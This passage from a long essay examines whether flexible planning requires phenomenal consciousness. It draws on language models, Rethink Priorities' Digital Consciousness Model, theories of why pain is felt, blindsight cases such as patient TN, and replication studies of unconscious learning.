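The description doesn't fit a language model when it acts. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that the model turns the words it receives into numbers and passes them through layers of artificial neurons to produce the next piece of text, then repeats the process. During training, an algorithm adjusted the strengths of the connections between these neurons so that the model predicted text more accurately, and usually adjusted them further so that its answers earned higher scores. But once training is over, an ordinary language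 model can write an answer without calculating any score. Its developers can add a separate program that scores several drafts and picks one, but the model can work without it. Similarly, natural selection shaped what animals want, but an animal deciding where to drink doesn't calculate how many descendants it will have.

A language model also takes many of its goals from the text in front of it. A user can ask an agent to make a program faster, then tell it halfway through that reliability is more important, and the agent will usually change its plan. It can even discuss whether the goal is worth pursuing. Training may have left the model with some stable aims, so this doesn't prove that it can question every goal, though people probably can't either. Still, language models are a counterexample to the claim that machines, unlike people, always consult a fixed objective.

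### Are the machines unconscious?

The following three claims can't all be true:

1. Flexible planning requires phenomenal consciousness.
2. Some AI agents plan flexibly.
3. Those agents are not phenomenally conscious.

Anyone who accepts the second and third claims has to reject the first, the necessity claim, at least in its conceptual and natural senses. The biological version could still be true, because it concerns evolved brains. But a defender of the necessity claim can accept that AI agents plan and conclude that they are conscious. Machines are evidence against the claim only if they have no experience, and people disagree about whether they do.

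Many people are confident that machines have no experience. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* quotes an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV which states that artificial intelligences "do not feel joy or pain". The Pope also denies that they understand what they produce. The essay takes the same view of consciousness but holds that we can accept that language models are intelligent and still deny that they experience anything. The argument from machines requires this combination of intelligence without experience. It needs independent evidence that the machines lack experience, because assuming that intelligence and experience are separate comes close to assuming its conclusion.

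On certain theories, some of the evidence suggests that such a system may be conscious. Mint describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to count to five while introspecting deeply. Its answer contained only the numbers, but the researchers found other words represented in the model's internal layers, including "half way" around the middle of the count and "done" at the end. They argued that these words occupy something like a global workspace, which makes information available to the rest of the network. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when it enters such a workspace in the brain. In Block's terms, however, this is evidence of access consciousness, not of feeling.

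The Digital Consciousness Model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities and its collaborators, is the broadest attempt to weigh such evidence. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon-based molecules or representing itself differently from other things. The indicators are evidence about 20 broader features, such as attention and self-modelling, and those features are evidence about consciousness.

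How strongly each feature counts depends on which theory of consciousness is true, so the model runs the calculation separately for 13 "stances". These include global workspace theory and looser views, such as that conscious systems resemble living organisms. Every system starts with a 1/6 probability of being conscious. The model adjusts this based on the evidence, then averages the results across the stances.

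| System | Average across stances | Most favourable stance |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 96% (resemblance to living organisms) |
| Chickens | 47% | 82% (goal-directed control of a body) |
| 2024 language models | 8% | 57% (cognitive complexity) |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 0.6% | 3% (one theory of recurrent processing) |

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8 percent chance of being conscious. They chose a starting probability of 1/6 mainly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they put more trust in the direction and strength of the evidence. On their figures, the evidence about language models is 0.43 times as likely if the models are conscious as it is if they aren't. With that ratio, someone who started at 50 percent would drop to about 30 percent, and someone who started at 1 percent would drop to a little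 below half a percent.

The data are also limited. Sixteen experts answered questions about language models, though ten of them answered only some of the questions, and two experts answered questions about chickens. Shiller and colleagues filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves. They treat many related indicators as independent, which can exaggerate the evidence.

One of the 13 stances, "simple valence", treats representing things as good or bad as a sign of consciousness. The evidence favoured consciousness in language models on only four stances, including this one. But as we have seen, it is hard to establish that a system represents anything as bad. One of the model's indicators is whether a system consistently prefers some activities or states and avoids others. The two-route program does that even when none of its rewards is negative. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge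 that an expert's answer on this indicator may depend on what the expert thinks a preference is.

The results support the argument from machines less than they might seem to. They concern language models from 2024, before there were agents that could finish a week's work, and Shiller and colleagues didn't think those models were the best candidates for AI consciousness. The newer agents are better evidence that machines can plan, but we can't assume the results apply to them. The model behind the results also leaves out theories based on free energy, including the account from Solms and colleagues, which ties feeling to planning under uncertainty more directly than most of the included stances do.

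The two-route program is a safer example than a language model because almost everyone agrees that it is unconscious. It is a counterexample to the claim that all flexible planning requires experience, unless even a few lines of arithmetic can feel something. A defender of that claim can still argue that more open-ended planning requires experience, but then has to explain which additional ability requires it and why a more capable program couldn't have that ability too.

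## What felt pain might do that a computed cost cannot

Pain is an obvious place to look for an ability that requires experience, because it is hard to believe that something so unpleasant does nothing. Scientists have proposed several functions for it. To check each proposal, we can describe the same mechanism, with every signal and connection, without assuming that anyone feels anything, and then ask what would stop working. If nothing would, the proposal may explain why the mechanism is useful, but it does not explain why pain is felt.

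This test has a limit. We can describe a fire without mentioning its heat, but the fire is still hot. Likewise, a brain might be unable to run a mechanism without feeling, even if we can describe the mechanism without mentioning feeling.

### Why pain is not just information

Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, apply much the same test to the usual explanations of pain. A smoke alarm, which people often compare to pain, could be connected directly to an evacuation order without anyone having to feel alarmed. A self-driving car that uses a reward function to learn to avoid danger also seems to manage without feeling.

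When the cook touches the hot plate, a reflex pulls the hand away, so that can't be all pain is for. Pain might make the cook avoid hot plates in future, but a stored record could do the same. It might also help the cook's brain work out which earlier action led to the burn, such as reaching without looking. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and programs tackle it by calculation. Kolodny and colleagues conclude that motivation, aversion and credit assignment are all matters of information, and that pain would contribute nothing of its own if it did only these things.

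They ask the same question about regret. Chris Frith and Thomas Metzinger have suggested that regret helps people absorb the norms of their group. But why should regret hurt, if a person could simply make a mental note not to repeat the action?

The hurting may do nothing, or it may simply be the form that this information takes in brains like ours. Kolodny and colleagues assume instead that the hurting evolved because it does something extra, and they look for a function that isn't informational.

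### Pain as the price of a bid

Their proposal comes from the biology of honest signals. When a bird returns to the nest with food, its chicks all beg noisily, and the parent can't see which is hungriest. If begging took no energy, a well-fed chick could beg as loudly as a starving one, and the parent couldn't use the noise to tell them apart. But begging does take energy, so loud begging is worthwhile only for a chick that badly needs the food.

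Signals inside a body might need a similar check. Kolodny and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Harris, Weiss and Zahavi that some of the chemicals neurons use to communicate are toxic because the toxicity tests the neurons' quality. The toxicity would then have a function separate from the message, and Kolodny and colleagues think the same is true of the hurtfulness of pain.

They place this idea in an actor-critic architecture, a standard design in reinforcement learning. One part of the system, the actor, selects actions, and another, the critic, evaluates the results and adjusts the actor. In their version there are many actors, each of which is a process in the brain that promotes one plan in one kind of situation. The actors compete for control of the body as follows:

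1. Each actor has an account that reflects how well its past confidence has turned out.
2. To compete for control, an actor has to pay a cost from its account. The cost is the same for every actor, so those with larger balances can afford it more easily.
3. After the action, the critic assesses the outcome, and the actor's account goes up or down.

Pain is the paying of the cost, and more intense pain means a higher cost. Positive feelings top up the accounts.

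One of their examples is a person reaching for blackberries deep in a thicket. Suppose the actor that favors pushing on through the thorns has 12 in its account, the actor that favors trying the other side has 3, and the price is 4 because of the thorns. Only the first actor can pay, which leaves it with 8. If the berries are sweet, it might gain 7 and end up with 15. If they are sour and the scratches are deep, it might lose 6 and end up with 2, too little to compete next time. An actor that regularly overrates its plan therefore empties its account.

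Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the actors are loops of neurons that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back through the thalamus. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, and researchers have mapped about 50 regions of them that these loops pass through in mice. The loops are plausible candidates because they enable one action while inhibiting others, and because they change with learning. The proposal predicts that they carry signals of bidding strength, which pain depletes and positive feelings restore, and that these signals are distinct from those of reward and prediction error. Researchers can test this, but Kolodny and colleagues don't report having found such signals.

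The blackberry example would still work if the thorns didn't hurt. Touching them could instead trigger a deduction from a budget, and the overconfident actor would still use up its budget. Deductions and balances are also information, so Kolodny and colleagues' objection to other accounts applies to their own.

It is also unclear who bears the cost. A chick's begging is honest because the chick spends its own energy on it. In the brain, the actors bear the cost, but the whole animal feels the pain. Presumably the actors feel nothing, so the deduction from their balances keeps their bids honest. And if the brain already tracks these balances, it could perhaps compare them directly, without any bidding. Kolodny and colleagues have a partial answer to this last point, based on the biologist Amotz Zahavi's argument that signals need testing even between individuals with identical interests, because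 communication can go wrong. This is a reason for parts of a brain to impose costs on each other, but it does not explain why anyone would need to feel them.

Kolodny and colleagues ask why the cost has to be felt. They reply that their article is about the function of pain, and they cite a theory that experience consists of certain patterns in how a system's states change over time. If that theory is right, a brain that incurs the cost in the right way thereby feels pain. This is a version of the identity claim, and it needs support from something other than the usefulness of honest bids.

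They also ask why pain should work better than a direct connection that lets the critic suppress a bad actor. They answer, "It isn't necessarily." Pain may have evolved by chance and then become impossible to abandon, much as chicks can get trapped in wasteful begging because any chick that stops loses food to its siblings. Perhaps a brain with competing actors has no stable arrangement without pain.

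If so, pain would be biologically necessary, much as water is necessary for Block's hydraulic computer. But the only support for this is the analogy with chicks. Kolodny and colleagues also grant that a direct connection might work as well, so they give up any claim that planners in general need pain.

### Pain and free choice

Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, make the stronger claim that pain is necessary for an animal that predicts the outcomes of several actions and chooses freely among them. They argue that such an animal needs a strong motive to attend to its injury that still leaves it able to do something more urgent, such as running from a predator on a wounded leg. In their view, an animal that follows fixed rules has no use for pain, because a rule such as "if the skin is too hot, withdraw" is enough, and more complicated rules can handle more complicated situations.

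In the mechanism they propose, the brain compares what the senses report with what it expected and with the animal's goals. The differences affect a model of the animal, which settles into a particular state, and hormones spread the effects of that state. If the animal is in pain, the hormones make escaping and guarding the wound easier to trigger and everything else harder. The animal can also predict how each available action would change a general signal of good and bad, perhaps the level of a hormone, and choose the action with the best result.

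A computer can set priorities like this with an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend its current task and deal with something urgent. Designers rank interrupts so that a more urgent one can take over. A robot with a damaged leg could stop work to protect the leg, but still run if the building caught fire. Instead of the hormone, the robot could use a number that all its routines can read.

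Farnsworth and Elwood would probably reply that this robot is only an automaton. They accept that anticipation alone doesn't require pain, because a finite state automaton, a machine that moves among a limited set of states by fixed rules, could predict outcomes and act on them. They think pain becomes necessary when an animal independently evaluates its options in a common currency. They argue that no automaton could do this, because the evaluation involves an indeterminate number of states and the whole organism carries it out.

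But the program that chose between the thorns and the detour followed a fixed rule to evaluate its options in a common currency, and its choice depended on its own thirst as well as on what was in front of it. Farnsworth and Elwood estimate that 1 percent of a fruit fly's roughly 100,000 neurons could produce 10³⁰⁰ states, which is roughly the number of combinations possible if each of 1,000 neurons is either on or off. That number is enormous but finite. Farnsworth and Elwood need to explain more clearly what free choice adds to a complicated calculation.

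They also cite research in which reinforcement learning programs performed better when engineers gave them simulated emotions, such as joy and distress. This suggests that a general signal of good and bad is useful. But if simulated distress is enough to improve a program's choices, the research is evidence that a computed cost is useful, not that a felt one is.

Farnsworth and Elwood see no need for a special part of the brain that generates experience. To them, pain is just what it is like to be in that state of the self-model, and it feels bad because the state is far from the one the animal is trying to reach. If this identity claim is true, any system in the right state would hurt, including a machine, so the requirement would not apply only to living things. Without that claim, their argument shows at most that animals which choose flexibly benefit from a strong and adjustable priority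 signal.

They conclude that all vertebrates probably feel pain, and that crabs, octopuses and some insects plausibly do, partly because of experiments in which crabs and bees weighed harm against reward. Mussels, which spend their adult lives attached to a rock, may have too few options to need pain.

### Sensation and the sense of self

Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, suspects that only mammals and birds feel anything. He thinks octopuses, frogs and bees have only what he calls cognitive consciousness, which is close to Block's access consciousness, and that this is enough for choosing and planning. So he denies that planning requires feeling, although he thinks feeling evolved because it is useful.

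Humphrey's account of how sensation evolved starts with a simple sea creature that wriggled one way when touched by salt and another way in red light. The wriggle reflected whether the stimulus was good or bad for the creature. When its descendants needed a record of what was happening to them, they could get one by copying the commands for their own responses. Later, when wriggling was no longer useful, the commands went to the brain's map of the body instead of to the muscles. This created a feedback loop in which activity could circulate and settle into complex, stable patterns. Humphrey thinks we experience these patterns as sensations.

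Humphrey links the last step to warm blood. Nerve signals speed up by about 5 percent for each degree Celsius, so they would travel almost three times as fast at 37 °C as at 15 °C, and the extra speed would help the loops sustain themselves. He calls the whole sequence "something of a try-on" and expects it to be partly right at best.

Humphrey bases his view of the purpose of sensation on blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they say they can't see. They tend not to regard this ability as their own. He infers that without any sensations we would have no sense of self. Once animals had a sense of self, he thinks, they began to matter to themselves in a new way and could use their own feelings to understand what others felt.

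Not all of the blindsight evidence fits this account. Humphrey also describes a man whose strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides. The man said he had no visual sensations, yet he commented on what was in front of him without being asked. Losing visual sensation may therefore not be enough to make people disown what they see.

On Humphrey's account, an animal without feeling could still plan and avoid thorns, but it would lose the sense that its life matters to it. A robot could rank its own survival above everything else and label signals as coming from its own body, but it is much less clear whether that would give it anything like our sense of self. This function of feeling is therefore harder to replace than a bid or a priority, but it is separate from planning or weighing pain. Humphrey thinks there is probably nothing it is like for a frog to feel pain, so on his view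 animals can cope with damage without felt pain.

### Remembering where the danger was

Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, thinks feeling first evolved to help animals use their own past. Evolution can change a reflex only over generations, and it also limits what simple conditioning can do. But an animal that can recall its past can change its behavior within moments.

Suppose an early mammal is looking for food and smells something it last smelled when it was afraid. The memory brings back the fear, which makes the animal slow down or stop. At the same time, the animal's location activates place cells in its hippocampus, which are neurons that respond to particular locations. The location becomes linked with the fear, so returning there will evoke the fear again. After enough of these experiences, the animal has a map of its territory that includes the dangers, and it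 can choose safer routes. On this account, fear can slow or redirect an action that is already under way and doesn't have to start one.

A robot could build the same map by adding a penalty to each location where something went wrong. Lacalli acknowledges that unconscious mechanisms might control motivation through memory just as effectively as conscious ones, and that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that consciousness has an advantage. He suggests that feeling might tag memories so that the brain can find them more easily, or might make a recalled memory more forceful, but he has no argument for choosing between them.

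Lacalli also considers whether consciousness could reduce the number of connections the brain needs between neurons. If the brain could broadcast a conscious signal, perhaps through its electromagnetic field, it might need fewer connections, as Wi-Fi reduces the need for cables. But he points out that this advantage would disappear if unconscious signals could be broadcast the same way.

Lacalli's best argument starts from the variety of feelings. Fear, hunger and the smell of smoke are easy to tell apart, and each seems suited to its situation. The brain circuits behind them are unlikely to have become so varied and well suited by chance. He concludes that natural selection shaped these circuits, which it could do only because the feelings affected behaviour.

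Selection probably shaped the circuits, but it could have done so through their effects on behaviour, and the feelings might have become more varied as a by-product, like the blue colour of feathers, which doesn't help a bird to fly. *Consciousness at sea* adds that this depends on whether valence and feeling belong to the same trait, and biologists disagree about how to decide what counts as one trait. So Lacalli gives reasons to think that feeling could be useful to an animal with a good memory, but not that the animal needs it.

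### A conscious machine that does not suffer

Even if consciousness helps a planner, the planner may not have to suffer. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) ask whether a machine could have the benefits of consciousness without the suffering. They are responding partly to Metzinger, who claims that a system must suffer to motivate itself and become truly intelligent. Edelman also helped develop the bidding proposal.

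In Metzinger's account, to suffer is to identify with an inescapable negative experience. The sufferer has a model of itself but doesn't recognise it as a model, so whatever happens in the model seems to be happening to the sufferer itself. Agarwal and Edelman consider removing a machine's self-model or its sensitivity to negative experiences, but they think the machine needs both to function well. They also consider making the machine constantly aware that its self is only a model, but expect this to slow it down.

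They prefer to have the machine identify with awareness itself, as some experienced meditators report doing. Negative experiences would still occur, and the machine would still avoid their causes, but it would no longer experience itself as their subject.

This separates consciousness from suffering, but not clearly from felt badness, because the negative experiences remain. It is hard to make sense of an unpleasant experience that is unpleasant for nobody. Chalmers's Vulcans are a clearer example of consciousness without felt badness, since they have no negative experiences.

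Agarwal and Edelman also suggest switching off the self-model during routine work. Monitoring programs would switch it on again if the machine faced a difficult choice or a serious threat. Until then the machine would be a kind of zombie and couldn't suffer. But these programs would have to detect a serious threat while the machine felt nothing, so at least some evaluation of harm would happen without feeling.

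Agarwal and Edelman also cite simulations in which agents did better with a mixture of positive and negative states than with positive states alone. The result may show that negative signals help a system learn, but unless the simulated agents felt something, it gives us no reason to think the signals have to be unpleasant. Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether their own designs would work as well as a machine that suffers.

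*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends avoiding the problem by building AI systems that aren't conscious. Agarwal and Edelman agree that this would be the simplest way to prevent suffering, but they worry that if consciousness makes machines more effective, companies will build conscious ones anyway.

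## What people can and cannot do without awareness

Brain damage and laboratory techniques can make people unaware of something while leaving them able to respond to it. If conscious experience helps people plan, they should plan worse without it, so these cases look like the most direct evidence we could get on whether planning requires consciousness.

### A blind man in a corridor

People with blindsight can respond to things they say they can't see. They usually have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, they can tell an X from an O, or a moving object from a still one, when someone makes them guess.

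Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry cite the case of TN, a blind man. Two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain when he was 52, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*. Researchers later showed him small white circles at 64 positions on a screen, and *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* notes that he couldn't report any of them. But when Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues asked him to walk down a long corridor without his stick, he walked around the obstacles they had put there. In everyday life he still used a stick and a guide, even though people had told him what he could do.

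Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry infer that TN's lack of visual experience made him unwilling to find his own way, which fits their phenomenal worthiness hypothesis. But TN could still feel things as good or bad. Presumably he still enjoyed his dinner and was afraid of falling down the stairs. Without the experience of seeing, he couldn't tell whether there was a step ahead, so he had a good reason to use a stick.

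His remaining vision was also very limited. According to *Audiovisual Association Learning in the Absence of Primary Visual Cortex*, he couldn't perceive colour, movement or the shapes of objects by sight, although he could tell facial expressions apart better than chance. Vision that limited isn't enough to find a particular shop, however motivated he was.

*Unconscious knowledge* draws almost the opposite conclusion from cases like this. It argues that the patient, TN, showed "cognitive autonomy" because he walked around the obstacles without help and nobody made him guess where they were. This is partly right, because TN chose his own path around each box. But the walk was the researchers' idea, and avoiding a box is much simpler than planning a journey.

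### Block's objection

Philosophers were arguing about blindsight before anyone tested TN. Anthony Marcel had observed that a thirsty patient with blindsight won't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of their visual field. Robert Van Gulick and Owen Flanagan, among others, took such cases as evidence that experience lets people use what they perceive to start and guide their actions.

Block (1995) accepts that the patient doesn't reach for the glass, but rejects the inference that reaching for it requires phenomenal consciousness. The patient doesn't experience the glass, but also can't use the information that it is there to reason or decide what to do. The patient therefore lacks both phenomenal and access consciousness of the glass. The lack of access already explains why the patient doesn't reach for it, so the failure to reach isn't evidence that phenomenal consciousness is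 needed too.

The loss of experience might still cause the loss of access, in which case Van Gulick and Flanagan would be right. But blindsight can't confirm this, because both experience and access are missing.

As a more useful case, Block imagines a patient with "superblindsight", who has access to information about things on his blind side without any visual experience of them. Ordinary blindsight patients need someone to prompt them to guess, but this one has learned to prompt himself. The thought that there is an X to his left, on his blind side, just comes to him, much as some people know roughly what time it is. He trusts these thoughts and acts on them, so he would reach for a glass there if he were thirsty. But he says there is nothing it is like to see the X, whereas he sees an X on his good side in the normal way.

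Nobody has found such a patient, which Block finds striking. This might mean that people normally have to experience visual information before they can use it freely. But the damage that causes blindsight also cuts off most of the visual information that normally reaches the rest of the brain, and what is left may be too weak to produce a spontaneous thought.

Daniel Dennett objects that the example is convincing only because the patient knows so little. We can easily believe that someone could know there is an X on the left without seeing it. But suppose the patient also knew the X's exact colour, its texture and how the light fell on it, and could keep track of all this as the X moved. Dennett doubts that we would still believe he wasn't seeing it. The challenge is reasonable, but detail can't be all there is to seeing, because people with very poor eyesight may make out only a vague shape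 and still see it.

Real blindsight may also involve some experience. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* distinguishes patients who report no awareness from those with "type II" blindsight, who may be aware that something moved quickly without seeing what it was. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight in general is conscious vision so poor that patients are reluctant to call it seeing. If he is right, these patients are acting, badly, on faint experiences, so their behavior doesn't show how people act without any experience.

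More conscious experience doesn't always help, though. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* describes a patient, JK, whose remaining conscious vision seems to interfere with movement. This is only one patient, but the case is a reason not to assume that any surviving experience must make the surviving abilities possible.

### Learning from invisible symbols

Experiments on healthy people avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare how the same person responds to seen and unseen things. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) tested whether people could learn to win money from symbols they couldn't see. They flashed each symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled images, which kept people from seeing it. Participants then chose between a safe option, which paid nothing, and a risky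 one. The symbol determined whether the risky option would win £1, lose £1 or do neither.

The 20 participants played 360 rounds, with new symbols every 120. They won an average of £7.50, whereas random responses would break even on average, and by the end of a session they were responding correctly about 63 percent of the time. When the researchers finally showed them the symbols, they didn't recognise any, but they liked the winning symbols more than the losing ones. Activity in the ventral striatum also followed the values and prediction errors calculated by a standard learning program.

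That program learns the way people form habits, without a model of what will happen next. Even if the finding is correct, it shows that people can learn a simple preference from an unseen cue, not that they can plan with one. Pessiglione and colleagues also point out that people would have learned the task in a round or two if they had seen the symbols.

The finding has not held up well. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) followed the original design and registered their plan in advance in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*. FORRT's replication database lists the attempt, under *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, as a failed replication that found evidence against unconscious learning.

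In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) later tested whether people could at least use what they had already learned. People learned to approach one symbol and avoid another, and the researchers scored them on a scale where 0 means responding to both in the same way. They scored 2.90 when they could see the symbols and 0.03 when the symbols were masked. The researchers then masked the symbols that people had learned in plain view, and the average fell to −0.26, which was not reliably different from zero. People couldn't use what they had learned about the symbols when they didn't see them.

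*Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) tested habits. Each of four symbols stood for one of two ice creams, and people practised taking or passing up each symbol's ice cream until they were right about 98 percent of the time. The researchers then changed which ice cream earned points, so the practised response was wrong for half the symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct responses from the 75 people in the final analysis.

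| Ice cream | Correct response | Symbol visible | Symbol masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still earns points | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Now earns points | Take | 54% | 44% |
| Still earns nothing | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| No longer earns points | Pass | 67% | 56% |

When people could see the symbols, their habits interfered and they did much worse if the correct response had changed. The change made almost no difference when they couldn't see the symbols. They then passed slightly more often than they took, whichever symbol was shown.

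This result complicates the case for the necessity claim. If awareness mattered specifically for flexible planning, an unseen symbol should still trigger the old habit and fail to guide people's actions only when they had to override that habit. Instead, unseen symbols did not trigger even the habit. The masks may have prevented the symbols from influencing any action, and Höhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may have been too strong.

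*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* reports that people did learn from masked arrows that predicted gains and losses, but stopped learning when a flash on the other side of the screen drew their attention away. This suggests that some of the negative results could be due to where people were attending, but the effect needs independent replication, which the earlier effect failed.

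### Gaps between a cue and its outcome

Learning may also depend on awareness when the brain has to connect events separated in time. In delay conditioning, the cue is still present when the outcome arrives. In trace conditioning, the cue ends first, so the brain has to keep some trace of it until the outcome. Robert Clark and Larry Squire tested both in 1998 by having people watch a silent film while a particular sound signalled that a puff of air was about to hit their eye. In the delay version, people learned to blink at that sound whether or not they had noticed what it signalled. In the trace version, only those who had noticed learned to blink at it.

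This fits the idea that awareness helps the brain hold on to information, which planning requires. But everyone in this experiment could hear the sounds, though some didn't know what the sounds predicted. This is a different kind of unawareness from not seeing a symbol at all, and it has even less to do with whether someone feels anything.

Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, tested masked symbols with and without a gap in time, and people failed to learn which action to take in either case. The gap therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* reports that people learned about electric shocks from masked faces despite a gap. When the researchers showed them the faces again, their first comparison found no difference in how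 much people expected a shock or how much they sweated. The researchers then checked whether the order of the faces had obscured an effect. This check was reasonable, but a result that depends on it is less convincing than one from a planned comparison.

### How to tell whether someone was aware

Much of the disagreement is about how to measure awareness. Pessiglione and colleagues showed people pairs of masked symbols and asked whether the two looked different. On average, people were right 48 percent of the time, and nobody did significantly better than chance. But each person answered only 120 questions, so beating chance by the usual standard would have taken about 71 correct answers. Someone who glimpsed enough to get 65 right would have been counted as unaware. The group's average makes it unlikely that many people glimpsed that much, but the researchers had to exclude two others who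 could describe parts of the symbols, and both had won unusually large amounts of money.

A weak test of awareness can make people seem to have learned unconsciously when they have not. Suppose 30 out of 100 people notice a symbol, but the test identifies only 20 of them. The researchers will then classify 80 people as unaware, including 10 who noticed the symbol. If those 10 choose correctly 70 percent of the time and the other 70 guess, with a 50 percent chance of being right, the "unaware" group will be right 52.5 percent of the time. With enough data, this small difference from chance will look like unconscious learning.

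*Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* describes an earlier fear experiment in which 6 of the 10 people classified as unaware of which cue predicted a shock showed some knowledge of it when judged by a more lenient standard. Questionnaires at the end of an experiment are especially unreliable because people may have forgotten what they noticed. The paper concludes that sweating in response to a threat depends on conscious knowledge, while the startle reflex can change without it.

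Skora and her colleagues use a stricter test. After every round, people say whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they have any confidence in their answer. If they are right and have even a hunch, the researchers count them as aware and discard the round. In the 2024 experiment, this removed 17 percent of the rounds with masked symbols. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants because they were aware too often.

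But a strict test can also hide a real effect. Suppose an unseen symbol influences someone's brain, and the person notices only a faint hunch. The researchers would throw out exactly the rounds in which the symbol had the most influence. A hunch is a conscious experience, as they say in defense of this rule, but having a hunch about a symbol isn't the same as seeing it.

In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) also looked for learning that people's choices might not reveal. The heart normally slows down more after a mistake than after a success. When people had noticed the symbol, the gap between heartbeats just after the result was about 23 milliseconds longer for a loss than for a win. When they hadn't noticed it, the difference was about 1 millisecond, so their bodies probably hadn't learned anything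 that their choices didn't show. Overall, the better-controlled studies suggest that people learn little or nothing about how to act from symbols they don't see.

Moncoucy and colleagues consider these experiments rather decisive evidence that this kind of learning requires awareness. They suggest this is probably because people have to feel rewards to make full use of them. But the researchers hid only the symbols. Whenever people took a risk, they could see whether they had won or lost a token, and were presumably pleased or annoyed. They failed to learn despite feeling the reward, so the experiments can't show whether people could learn from a reward they didn't feel.

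### Unconscious liking

Winkielman and Berridge's research is more relevant to this question because it concerns the positive or negative reaction itself. In experiments they published with Julia Wilbarger in 2005, people judged whether faces were male or female. Before each face, the researchers flashed a happy or angry expression that people didn't notice. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy expressions than after angry ones. In a second experiment, thirsty people were also willing to pay more for the drink after happy expressions. But they didn't report feeling any better or worse, so Winkielman and Berridge concluded that the expressions had caused a reaction that people didn't feel.

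Alternatively, the thirsty participants may have consciously enjoyed the drink more without knowing why. This might not have shown up in their mood ratings, because a happy face could make a drink taste better without noticeably improving anyone's mood.

Berridge and Winkielman also point to babies born without most of their forebrain, who still lick their lips at sweet tastes and grimace at bitter ones. If feeling depends on the cortex, these reactions are unfelt. Merker, however, thinks the upper brainstem is enough for experience. If he is right, the babies may well enjoy the sweet taste.

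Later work weakens the case that unseen pictures have much emotional effect. In 2015, Lähteenmäki and colleagues reported five experiments with 178 people, who rated after each trial how clearly they had seen the picture. When people reported seeing nothing, they couldn't tell pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones, and the pictures had no measurable effect on their later responses. This casts doubt on the first step in the drink experiment, in which an unseen face is supposed to cause an emotional reaction, although the study didn't repeat that experiment.

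Researchers have also tested whether people can come to like something without noticing what it appeared with. *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) re-examines a task in which people watch for a target on a screen while other images appear in pairs. Moran and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,478 people. Among participants classed as "unaware" by the original test of awareness, they found a small effect of the pairings on liking. They found no effect when they used any of three other tests. We would expect this if the original test had missed some people who noticed the pairs.

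There is some evidence that the brain can adjust effort to a reward without the person knowing its size. *How the brain translates money into force* (2007) reports that people squeezed a handgrip harder for larger sums of money, even when they couldn't say how much was at stake. But they knew they were playing for money and wanted to win it, so the amount they couldn't report changed how hard they pursued a goal they already had.

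### Unconscious goals

Some psychologists have claimed that people can also acquire a goal without knowing it. In 2001, John Bargh and his colleagues had people search a grid of letters for words. People whose grid included words such as "win" and "succeed" found more words in later puzzles than the others did. The researchers thought the words in the first grid had activated a goal to do well, which people then pursued without being aware of it.

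In 2013, Christine Harris and her colleagues tried to repeat two of these experiments and found no effect in either. However, a 2016 meta-analysis of 133 studies by Evan Weingarten and colleagues found that this kind of cue had a small average effect on behaviour. The effect may be real in some situations, but it seems too small and too unreliable to support the idea of an unconscious planner that works much as the conscious mind does.

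In the original experiment, people could see the words and consciously solved the puzzles. At most, they didn't know why they were trying so hard, so even this experiment isn't a good example of planning without experience.

A better test is whether people can follow an instruction they haven't consciously seen. A 2012 study reported that they could, and that invisible instructions could make them do arithmetic. Tal and Mudrik repeated the study in two experiments large enough to detect the effect and didn't find it (*No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules*).

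### Acting during a seizure

During some epileptic seizures, people carry on with what they were doing but don't seem to be conscious. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described a piano student who would pause briefly at the start of a seizure and then go on playing skilfully. Another patient walked home through busy streets and later couldn't remember part of the route. A third kept driving, but sometimes discovered afterwards that he had gone through red lights.

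John Searle thought these patients were totally unconscious. They could still do what they had practised, but he thought they had lost the flexibility and creativity of normal behaviour, and he concluded that consciousness provides both. The driver fits Searle's argument well, because he could keep the car on the road out of habit but failed to weigh the danger of a red light against getting home sooner.

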